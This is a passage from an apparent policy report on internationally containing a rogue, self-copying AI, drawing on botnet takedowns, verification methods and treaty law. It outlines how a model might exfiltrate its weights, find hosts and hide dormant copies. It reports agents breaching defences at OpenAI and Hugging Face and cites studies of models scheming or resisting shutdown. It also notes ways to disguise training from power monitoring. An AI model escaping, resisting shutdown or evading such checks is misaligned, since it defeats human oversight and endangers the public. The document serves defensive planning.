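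A specialised AI that hunts down the rogue one, as Vermeer proposes, might help at this stage. Gruetzemacher thinks it is better suited to finding leftover copies than to the first hours, when cutting off infrastructure works faster. But the hunter would probably need as much freedom as the rogue AI, so governments might have to contain both.

### Conficker

Operations against botnets are the nearest precedents for this kind of response. Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers), appeared in November 2008. It exploited a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix about four weeks earlier. Many owners had not installed the fix, and millions of computers with pirated copies of Windows could not get it.

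Each day, the infected computers all generated the same list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's unidentified author could register one of these names and use it to send new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm produced the list, so they could register the names first and direct them to their own computers, called sinkholes. The sinkholes kept the author from reaching the infected machines. They also recorded the machines' addresses, which helped researchers find them.

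At first, one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a larger group took over after a meeting in Atlanta on February 3, 2009, about ten weeks after the Conficker worm appeared. Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN attended the meeting, along with Microsoft, the FBI, security researchers and the companies that manage endings such as .com.

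The group, later called the Conficker Working Group, had no special legal powers. The companies managing the domain endings voluntarily blocked domain names, and ICANN waived fees and contract terms that stood in the way. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, found that police agencies followed the work but could not or would not contribute formally.

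The group also needed China to block domain names ending in .cn, and worried that it might refuse. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday ended. However, they kept the data that their own sinkhole collected, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused friction. This precedent is only modestly hopeful for AI, because blocking a list of domain names reveals much less than opening a data centre to foreign inspectors.

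Later in February, the author released a version that, from April 1, would choose from 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 domain endings, most belonging to individual countries. According to the Rendon Group, responders had less than three weeks to enlist all the organisations managing those endings, and the vast majority cooperated. Some wanted a court order first. Piscitello notes that even one day's delay could hamper the response, because the list changed daily. ICANN also found that some of its contact details were wrong or led to someone with no authority to act. By late March at least 300 people were on the responders' mailing list, and some members feared that the author was reading it.

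The responders blocked every domain name on April 1, but they had missed two in March. Nearly a million machines upgraded to the new version, which could also pass updates directly between infected computers. In October 2009, about seven million computers were still infected. The responders had largely prevented the malware's author from using these computers, but members told the Rendon Group that their biggest failure was not getting them cleaned.

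### Emotet

The police had more authority and far more time to prepare when they took over Emotet in January 2021. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to infected computers for theft and extortion. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and Europol, its police counterpart, coordinated their work.

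The Emotet takeover followed a two-year investigation, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021). BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021) reports that German investigators had started even earlier, in August 2018. Governments facing an AI emergency could not count on having even two weeks to investigate.

Instead of simply switching off the operators' servers, the police used them. An FBI agent, Newman (2021), in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, sets out the method:

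1. Infected computers tried to contact Emotet's servers about every 15 minutes and downloaded updates automatically.
2. Police outside the United States gained access to some of the servers in their own country and replaced the malware on one of them with a file they had written.
3. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update.
4. The file changed the computers' encryption keys and gave them a new list of servers, all of which the police controlled. The operators could no longer reach them.

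The police acted on servers within their own jurisdictions. For infected computers in the United States, the FBI obtained a series of warrants under a rule that lets one judge authorise a remote search of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Newman said the FBI sought the warrant only out of caution, since foreign officers had replaced the file. The warrant covered only American computers, although machines worldwide were downloading the file. In the earlier example, B might well object if A's police changed software on the computers of B's citizens this way, so the three governments would do well to agree on it in advance.

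Investigators traced about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By February 19, over three weeks after the takeover, about 2,000 of the American machines, roughly 4%, had received the police file. Some of the others may have been switched off or already cleaned, but Newman wrote that thousands known to have been infected had still not received it.

The FBI warned authorities in more than 50 countries about compromised addresses at local hosting companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. German police used the captured servers to deliver a module that uninstalled Emotet from infected computers on April 25, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*. The police file did not remove other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet.

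*Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) reported that Emotet was active again on November 15, 2021, less than ten months after the takeover. Its operators were rebuilding it through TrickBot, a separate criminal network that still had access to infected computers. In May 2024, authorities acted against TrickBot and several similar programs, this time also arresting suspects and freezing illegal proceeds (Eurojust, *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems*, 2024).

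### Where the comparison fails

Neither program could change its own methods. When responders blocked Conficker's domain names, a person had to write a new version, which took two or three weeks. A capable AI system might change its methods within minutes, and each copy might try something different.

The Conficker and Emotet botnets both depended on instructions from outside. Responders beat Conficker's author to the domains where infected machines looked for instructions, and the police took over Emotet's servers. A copy of an AI system that has its own weights could keep planning after losing all contact with other copies. Cutting its connections would still limit what it could do, but nobody could send it a false update unless it was designed to accept updates.

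Botnets such as Conficker could run unnoticed on ordinary office computers, but a model with a trillion weights needs several expensive chips. Investigators could therefore start with the fairly small number of places that have such chips. This would help much less with a smaller model.

Some of Conficker's lessons apply to AI because they concern people and institutions. Responders lost time to outdated contact lists, missing legal authority and arguments about who should pay. Governments could deal with all of these before an AI emergency. ICANN has since set up a faster procedure for waiving contract terms during a security threat, and an AI agreement could create a similar one for cloud companies.

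### Can a model copy itself?

To escape in the way this response is meant to handle, a model would have to get hold of its own weights, send them out of the data centre, find a machine with enough memory and start running there. To persist, it would also have to keep paying for the machine or keep it hidden, and replace copies that people removed. Testers can make each step much easier, for instance by leaving the weights unprotected or supplying an empty machine. Success under those conditions would show that the model can carry out the steps, but not that it could get past a company's defences.

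In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past real defences inside the company and at Hugging Face, which took some of the skills a model would need to escape and persist. But breaking into another computer is different from setting up an independent copy there, so these events do not establish that a model can escape and persist unaided.

Other research is relevant to whether a model would try to copy itself. Gruetzemacher cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models schemed, pretended to share their developers' aims or resisted being shut down. His scenario of scattered, dormant copies is hypothetical, so it remains uncertain how well current models could copy themselves against determined opposition. Preparing for the possibility still seems reasonable, particularly since thieves could steal a model's weights and spread them regardless of what the model itself can do.

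### When the weights are public

If the developer has published the weights, people all over the world may have lawful copies. The developer can remove the file from its website but can't recall the copies, and a government can order their deletion only on its own territory. Even there, it would have trouble finding a copy on a disconnected drive.

Finding a rogue system's hosts is much harder when legitimate users run the same model. A hospital's copy could be identical to the rogue system's, so finding the weights on a machine would not show that the rogue system was running there. Investigators would have to establish what each copy was doing. Governments might also hesitate to ban the model outright, since many law-abiding users would depend on it.

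Barnett and colleagues warn that preventing the use of a powerful model becomes very difficult once its weights are public. Most of their remedies therefore apply before publication. They consider two technically ready: limiting the release of high-risk models and giving only selected users controlled access. They also propose models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but neither has a working prototype.

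After a model is published, governments can still limit how many copies run and how fast. Cloud companies could refuse to host the model or restrict it to customers they have checked. Governments could track sales of advanced chips, a measure Barnett and colleagues rate as technically ready, and use controls built into the chips if these ever become available. Somebody with a few chips could still run the model but would struggle to run thousands of copies.

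These limits work only for large models. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 20 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single high-end gaming card. To restrict a model that size, governments would have to limit or monitor ordinary computers, and Barnett and colleagues rate the technology for that as low in readiness. They hope consumer computers can stay exempt, unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous uses turn out to need very little compute. If a small published model did become dangerous, governments would probably prevent more harm by repairing the systems it could attack than by trying to collect its copies. Repairs would probably be slow too, since millions of computers stayed infected with the Conficker worm long after Microsoft had issued a fix.

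## Checking that every party has complied

If the governments of A, B and C all announce that they have stopped the system on their own territory, each will want to know whether the other two are telling the truth. A state that switches off its data centres loses the income and research they produce, and it may also lose its lead if a rival secretly keeps its own running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too.

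A two-day stoppage would use up little of a six-month lead, but nobody can promise at the start that containment will last only two days.

### The compliance dilemma

In a simple case with only two states, A and B, each has promised to shut down every data hall running the system. Each can keep that promise or secretly leave some halls on. The table gives invented scores from 0 (worst) to 10 (best), with A's score first.

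| | B contains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A contains | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| A continues | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B contains, A scores 10 by continuing and 7 by containing. If B continues, A scores 2 by continuing and 0 by containing. Whatever B does, A scores higher by continuing, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both continue and score 2, although each would score 7 if both contained.

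Now suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of catching a cheat within a day or two. If they do, the other state restarts its own systems and both states score 2. A state that cheats while the other contains can then expect a score of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, and the other state can expect 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

| | B contains | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A contains | 7, 7 | 1.5, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

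Containing is now A's best choice as long as B contains too. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth 10 − 8p to A, which is less than the 7 it gets from containing once p exceeds 37.5%. So verification can work without being perfect, but it has to be quick, because a party caught after a month has already had a month's advantage.

Even with verification, A still does slightly better by continuing if it expects B to cheat (2 against 1.5). A penalty for getting caught, such as sanctions worth even one point, would make containing the better choice.

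The dilemma also depends on how dangerous each government thinks the system is. If both were convinced that it would kill their own citizens, neither would gain by continuing. The temptation is greatest when a government believes the warning but thinks its own copies are under control. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add that a state that complies alone may get little in return, because an uncontrolled system elsewhere could still cause damage worldwide.

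### What each method can show

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the chips a state has declared and making sure it has no others. The table lists the main methods. The speeds are rough estimates that assume inspectors already have the access and equipment they need.

| Method | What it can show | Speed | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips should be at each site | Immediate, but only as current as the last update | The size and location of a country's computing power |
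| On-site inspectors | Whether particular machines are off or disconnected | Hours | Layout and equipment |
| Power and heat readings | Whether chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Minutes to a day | How busy the site is |
| Network seals and taps | Whether anyone has reconnected a cable, or what traffic has passed | Minutes to hours | Volume of traffic, and its contents if the tap is badly designed |
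| Classification of workloads | What the chips are running | Hours to weeks | Possibly code, data and weights |
| Satellite images | Where large sites are | Days | Little beyond what is visible from above |
| Intelligence | Potentially anything | Unpredictable | The sources of the agency that shares it |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that insiders know about | Unpredictable | Whatever the insider passes on |

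Inspectors use a register to find out where to look and how many chips to expect. They then count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that such inspections could begin immediately, whereas most of the technical methods need years of research.

MIRI's draft agreement requires states to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. That threshold is too high for containment. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a model with a terabyte of weights, so somebody could run a copy of the dangerous system on an unmonitored cluster. MIRI chose the threshold to prevent large training runs, and 16 chips would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,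 accepts that a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster, which is one reason he would rather stop such models from being trained.

Power readings are most useful for showing that a hall is off. Idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones, and an inspector can fit a meter to the supply cable without seeing any data. Telling one kind of work from another is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to identify training from simulated readings. During training, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the hall's power use rises and falls fairly regularly. Customers' requests arrive irregularly and don't produce this pattern. From five minutes of readings, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, with a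 false alarm rate of 1%.

An operator can disguise training by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93–267%.

The day-long test would be far more practical because it would produce far fewer false alarms. A day contains 288 five-minute readings, so a 1% false-alarm rate per reading would produce about three false alarms a day in each hall, or nearly 600 a day across 200 halls. The day-long test's false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about one every five days across the same halls.

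A more basic limitation for containment is that the method detects training, and a rogue system that has finished training would look much like any other model answering requests. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms, and Kimpson and colleagues had no readings from a real facility of this kind.

Seals are a simpler option for a hall that can go offline. An inspector unplugs the outside cables and fixes a numbered seal over each socket, so nobody can reconnect a cable without breaking a seal. The IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

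A data hall that serves a hospital has to stay connected, so inspectors would need to monitor its traffic instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a device for the line between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. It would record a digital fingerprint of everything that passes. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors could later use it to check whether the traffic an operator showed them matched what had passed. The device is still a schematic design.

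Inspectors could use compute accounting to find out what the chips are running. The operator lists every job, inspectors rerun some of the jobs to test the list, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip time is too little for a violation. This works well for limits on training, because a banned training run uses an enormous amount of chip time, but much less well for containment. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and accounts for 96% of their time over a day. The missing 4% is equivalent to 400 chips working all day, enough to run 25 copies of a model that needs 16 chips.

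### What a random inspection finds

Inspectors may not have time to visit every data hall. Suppose A and B have declared 200 halls between them and promised to switch them all off, and inspectors choose 50 at random to visit.

If inspectors visit 50 of 200 halls at random and ten halls are still running, the probability that all ten are among the 150 they don't visit is 150/200 × 149/199 × … × 141/191, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one hall is running, their chance of finding it is 50 in 200, or 25%.

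| Halls still running | Chance of finding at least one: 50 inspected | Chance of finding at least one: 100 inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 88% |
| 5 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 95% | 99.9% |

Random inspection therefore works well against widespread cheating but poorly against a single hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to visit 190 of the 200 halls to have a 95% chance of finding the one they were looking for. Under the scores in the payoff table, a 25% chance of getting caught is too low to deter cheating, because a cheat could expect 8 points, compared with 7 for complying. The temptation would be smaller in practice, since one hall would preserve less of a lead than ten. But if the system can copy itself, one hall may be enough to undo everyone else's containment.

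If the inspectors can visit 50 halls a day, they can cover all 200 in four days. This works only if nobody restarts a hall after they leave or moves the system to one they have already visited, so they need to seal each hall or leave a meter there. The figures also depend on inspectors recognising any breach in a hall they enter. That is a reasonable assumption if the parties promised to switch everything off, but much less so if some chips may keep working.

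### Sites that nobody has declared

A data hall that is missing from the list cannot be selected for inspection, however large the sample. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden sites is the task most likely to become impossible as dangerous systems need fewer chips.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling plants are unusually large for the size of the building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap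 and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could secretly run 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, though only under demanding conditions, and that no single detection method would rule this out.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could follow new chips from the few factories that make them to a monitored site. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips are comparable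 to H100s, they could form more than 60,000 clusters of 16, though most are probably in ordinary use.

For small sites, inspectors would probably have to rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's permission, but may be unable to prove what they have found without exposing a source. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on AI research, some not yet ready. One is the search warrant, which could also be useful in an emergency because B's police can enter a suspect building there faster than foreign inspectors can.

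### Why an emergency is harder

Most research on verification concerns rules that last for years. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors who find a banned training run in its third week may still be able to stop it in time, but compliance with emergency containment has to be checked sooner than that.

MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to list their large clusters and move them into monitored facilities, and requires them to update the list every 90 days. A state that suspects another can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, but either the United States or China could apparently veto a visit to its own site. If the visit goes ahead, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but an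 operator could still send model weights out by cable. If a one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to send, the operator could send more than 100 copies in 24 hours.

Inspectors therefore have to be on site before the emergency. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants. Each site would need about ten inspectors, allowing for shifts and leave, to keep two on duty at all times, one from each side. If the 200 halls were spread over 40 sites, that would come to about 400 inspectors. This seems affordable next to the cost of the data centres, but governments would have to recruit and vet the inspectors years before anyone knew whether they would be needed.

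Even resident inspectors can't show that a state has deleted a model, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves earlier versions, and somebody may have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. In the first days, a state can prove at most that the system is not running on the chips that inspectors know about.

### Protecting secrets during inspections

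Governments and companies have good reasons to keep foreign inspectors out. An inspector who can see what a data centre is running may learn how its models work, who its customers are or how the host country's armed forces use AI. An inspector could also steal the dangerous system's weights, which would spread the system that the inspection was meant to help contain.

Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch their chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips have no power. This could be done now because it needs no new technology, and it exposes no code or data because nothing is running. Governments could decide beforehand which few data halls must stay on, for instance because hospitals depend on them, and reserve the more intrusive checks for those.

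For halls that stay on, the remedies are less mature:

- Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which could let both sides run an agreed test without either seeing the other's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.
- A secure processor attached to each chip could compare what is in the chip's memory with what the operator has declared. The same work estimates that one version could take less than two years to design and test, after which engineers could fit it to existing chips.
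- Inspectors could rerun an operator's jobs in a small data centre that both sides guard. Baker and colleagues list building one among the tasks still to be done.
- A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows a claim to be true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a particular model produced a particular output, but the proofs are expensive to compute.

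Zero-knowledge proofs have a further weakness in an emergency. A hospital's supplier could use one to prove that an approved model had answered the hospital's requests, but the proof would not show what the other chips in the hall were doing, so the supplier would have to account for those separately.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that both verification methods built into chips and devices attached to them could still be circumvented until researchers made substantial progress. They also warned that verification could concentrate information and power, and recommended limiting it to large-scale computing. That limit would protect ordinary users, but it would also leave small clusters unchecked, and a rogue system could run on those.

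Military data centres are probably the hardest to inspect. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but he doubts leaders would accept the same for AI today. As a partial substitute, he suggests satellite images, analysis of power supplies and records of chip sales, but none of these would reveal 16 chips inside a large base. For sites like that, other states might have to rely on the owner's interest in keeping a system it can't control away from its weapons.

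## Legal authority that rests on consent

An inspector who enters a data hall, or a duty officer who orders it offline, needs legal authority to do so. In the example of a system running in countries A, B and C, an international body's authority over a data centre in B would normally depend on three links:

1. B agrees to a treaty.
2. The treaty gives the body a defined power, such as ordering the operator of a listed data centre to disconnect it for 48 hours.
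3. B's own law obliges the operator to obey.

### When a link is missing

If B hasn't joined the treaty, the body's orders don't bind it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted them. The body could still ask B for help, but the treaty wouldn't require B to agree.

If a state has joined a treaty that includes no power to give orders, it receives only advice. For example, the World Health Organization's temporary recommendations in a health emergency don't bind states.

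The third link is easy to forget because a government can sign a treaty without changing its domestic law. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that American courts could not enforce the ruling, because neither the treaties nor any act of Congress had made it domestic law. Texas executed José Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of an international obligation but broke no American law. The operator of a data centre could likewise keep a system running without breaking B's domestic law, even if B had a treaty obligation to shut it down.

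The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to pass its own laws to implement it. Australia's 1994 statute, for example, regulates international inspections and makes it an offence to interfere with the inspectors' monitoring equipment. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, under which AI safety institutes could have development paused, would need similar laws in every participating country.

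### Consent before and during an emergency

B can consent in advance, by joining a treaty that lists the permitted measures, or at the time, by giving A's engineers permission to enter. The difference matters most if B changes its mind.

If a state gives consent at the time of an operation, it can usually withdraw it immediately. The Democratic Republic of the Congo let Ugandan troops operate in its east in the late 1990s and later objected to them. In 2005, the International Court of Justice found that Congo could withdraw its consent at any time and without any particular formality. Its consent had also covered only certain places and purposes. By the same reasoning, if B allowed A's engineers to disconnect a data centre, they would need separate permission to copy its disks.

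A state that consents by treaty stays bound until it withdraws under the treaty's terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

North Korea showed how a state can use a treaty's withdrawal clause during a crisis. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on March 12 it gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the notice on June 11, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it owed only one more day's notice.

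An AI treaty should therefore require a fresh notice period after any suspension, and that period should be longer than any emergency measure is likely to last. If the treaty required 90 days' notice and B announced its withdrawal on the first day of an emergency, B would still have to accept two days of isolation followed by a one-month extension. The treaty could also state that any measure already in force continues until its expiry date.

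B might refuse to comply. The other parties would then have a legal complaint, which would help them put pressure on B but would not disconnect the AI system.

### Inspecting and reporting

The IAEA has less power than the frequent calls for an "IAEA for AI" suggest. Its Statute lets it apply safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material is not put to military use, only where states have asked for them or agreed to them. Most states consent twice, first by joining the Agency and then by signing a safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of parties without nuclear weapons.

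Where the Statute's own safeguards apply, inspectors have "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for the material, and they can question people who work with it. Host-state officials may accompany the inspectors but may not delay them. Most safeguards agreements now in force define this access more narrowly.

If inspectors find a violation, the procedure is as follows:

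1. They report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation immediately.
3. The Board reports the violation to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials supplied.

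None of these steps allows the Agency to shut down a reactor. A similar procedure would help an AI body establish the facts, but it would be a poor way to stop a system. The Board decides such matters by simple majority, so a state under suspicion can't by itself block a report to the Security Council. The Statute also forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, a rule AI companies would want for anyone inspecting their data centres.

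A member can leave the Agency by written notice, and the Statute sets no waiting period. Leaving doesn't cancel the member's contracts for Agency projects, and a separate safeguards agreement ends only under its own terms.

### Asking for help

A government may want to contain a system but lack the engineers to do it. States adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* in September 1986, alongside the early-notification convention, to deal with the same problem after a nuclear accident.

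Any party may ask for help, even if the accident began elsewhere. It says what kind of help it needs, and each state it asks must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms. The requesting state keeps overall control of the work on its territory, while the helping state names someone to supervise its staff and equipment.

The Convention also settles in advance several questions that could otherwise take days to negotiate. Unless it has opted out, the requesting state gives visiting staff immunity from arrest for acts performed on duty and handles any lawsuits over damage they cause. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed assistance. Parties tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could send.

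Most of this would suit AI. If B found copies of the system in a data centre, it could ask A for people who knew the model, and they could start work without waiting for A and B to negotiate who would pay for any damage. B might hesitate to give A's engineers immunity, since some could be intelligence officers, but it could limit the immunity to named people and approved tasks.

Either side can ask to end the assistance at any time by written notice, and the two sides then arrange an orderly finish. Leaving the Convention takes a year. B can therefore send A's engineers home fairly quickly without losing the right to ask for help again. The weakness is that A can't provide assistance under the Convention unless B asks for it.

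### Inspections that a state cannot refuse

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention agrees in advance that inspectors may come without an invitation. Under Article IX, a party that suspects another of violating the Convention can seek clarification through the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. It can also request a challenge inspection of any place on the other party's territory. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Convention.

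The Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41. Neither the state that asked nor the state under suspicion may vote. If the Council fails to decide, the inspection goes ahead. This design is useful in emergencies because delay favours the inspectors, whereas under most voting rules it favours the state that wants nothing to happen.

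Inspectors can still take five days to get inside. The host must receive at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and then has up to 108 hours to let them through the perimeter. The host may also use "managed access", for instance by covering sensitive papers or switching off computer screens. A large chemical plant is hard to hide in five days, but an operator could delete a model's weights or send them abroad in minutes.

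As far as is publicly known, no state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. Member states have repeatedly asked the OPCW's staff to be ready for one, according to an OPCW report from July 2025. One likely reason for the lack of requests is that a government whose suspicion proved wrong would be embarrassed and might face a request in return. Quieter methods, such as asking for clarification, carry less risk.

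An AI treaty could avoid some of this reluctance by letting technical staff request an inspection themselves. The OPCW's staff can't do this. In October 2025, the OPCW's Director-General told the Executive Council that the Secretariat cannot start an investigation and must wait for states to act.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear assistance | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | IAEA inspectors, under an agreement | The state that needs help | Another party to the treaty |
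| Can the host lawfully refuse? | Not within the agreed limits | It need not ask, and can end the help | No, unless the Council stops it |
| Strongest result | Report to the Security Council, loss of IAEA assistance | Foreign experts at work on site | Inspectors on site, followed by a report |
| Notice needed to leave | None stated for the IAEA; three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty | One year | 90 days |

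None of the three lets an international official switch off or seize anything that the host state owns.

### Syria's chemical weapons

In 2013 and 2014, other states removed chemical weapons from Syria with the government's formal consent. On August 21, 2013, rockets containing the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons to avert the strikes, and Syria accepted.

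| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 14, 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on a plan, and Syria submits its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| September 27 | The OPCW sets a timetable, and the Security Council makes it binding |
| October 1 | The first joint team from the OPCW and the UN arrives in Damascus |
| October 31 | The OPCW confirms that Syria has made its declared production equipment unusable |
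| January 7, 2014 | The first chemicals leave the port of Latakia |
| June 23 | The last declared chemicals leave |

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its own forces packed them and drove them to Latakia during a civil war, while a joint OPCW-UN mission oversaw the work. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships took the chemicals away, escorted by several navies, including Russia's and China's. An American ship then neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous ones at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed most of the rest.

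The last shipment left Syria nine months after the agreement, several months later than planned. But disabling the production equipment took only about a month, so Syria lost its declared means of making new weapons long before the existing ones were gone. AI containment could follow the same order, with engineers preventing new copies of a system before removing existing ones.

Whether Syria consented freely is debatable. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force, and the Security Council had not authorised an American attack. A government could use that argument to escape its obligations, but Syria did not. Seven months after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW's head reminded member states that all of Syria's obligations remained binding.

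The Security Council also backed the agreement by unanimously adopting resolution 2118, as Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction* reports. The resolution threatened measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply.

But the pressure did not produce an honest declaration. According to the research institute SIPRI, observers thought Syria's declared programme had been eliminated by 2016. Yet a senior UN official quoted by Scoop said the OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that the declaration was complete. In April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. In 2020, according to HSToday, the OPCW's Executive Council reasoned that Syria could not have declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons because it had continued to use them.

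The new Syrian government has invited inspectors back. Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) records that more than 100 further sites may have been involved in the old programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations since March 2025. In August 2025 they also learned of some undeclared items, but Syria and the OPCW postponed a visit because of poor security, as the OPCW reported in April 2026.

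The operation was still worthwhile, since 1,300 tonnes of chemicals can no longer kill anyone. The same result would be much less reassuring for AI, because a hidden copy of a model, unlike a hidden stock of sarin, can multiply.

### What the European Commission can order

A government that has agreed to contain a system still has to make companies act. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) comply with the Act, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores the request may face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, but no public case of it restricting a model was found.

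The Commission's recall power is the clearest of the three national or regional powers discussed here, but it was written to regulate the market. A recall would stop the provider from supplying the model in Europe, though not elsewhere. If the system were running on machines the provider couldn't reach, the provider could fully obey the Commission without stopping the system.

The process can also be slow. The Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts, although it can skip this step in urgent cases. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it might not have covered the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

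### How the United States suspended two models

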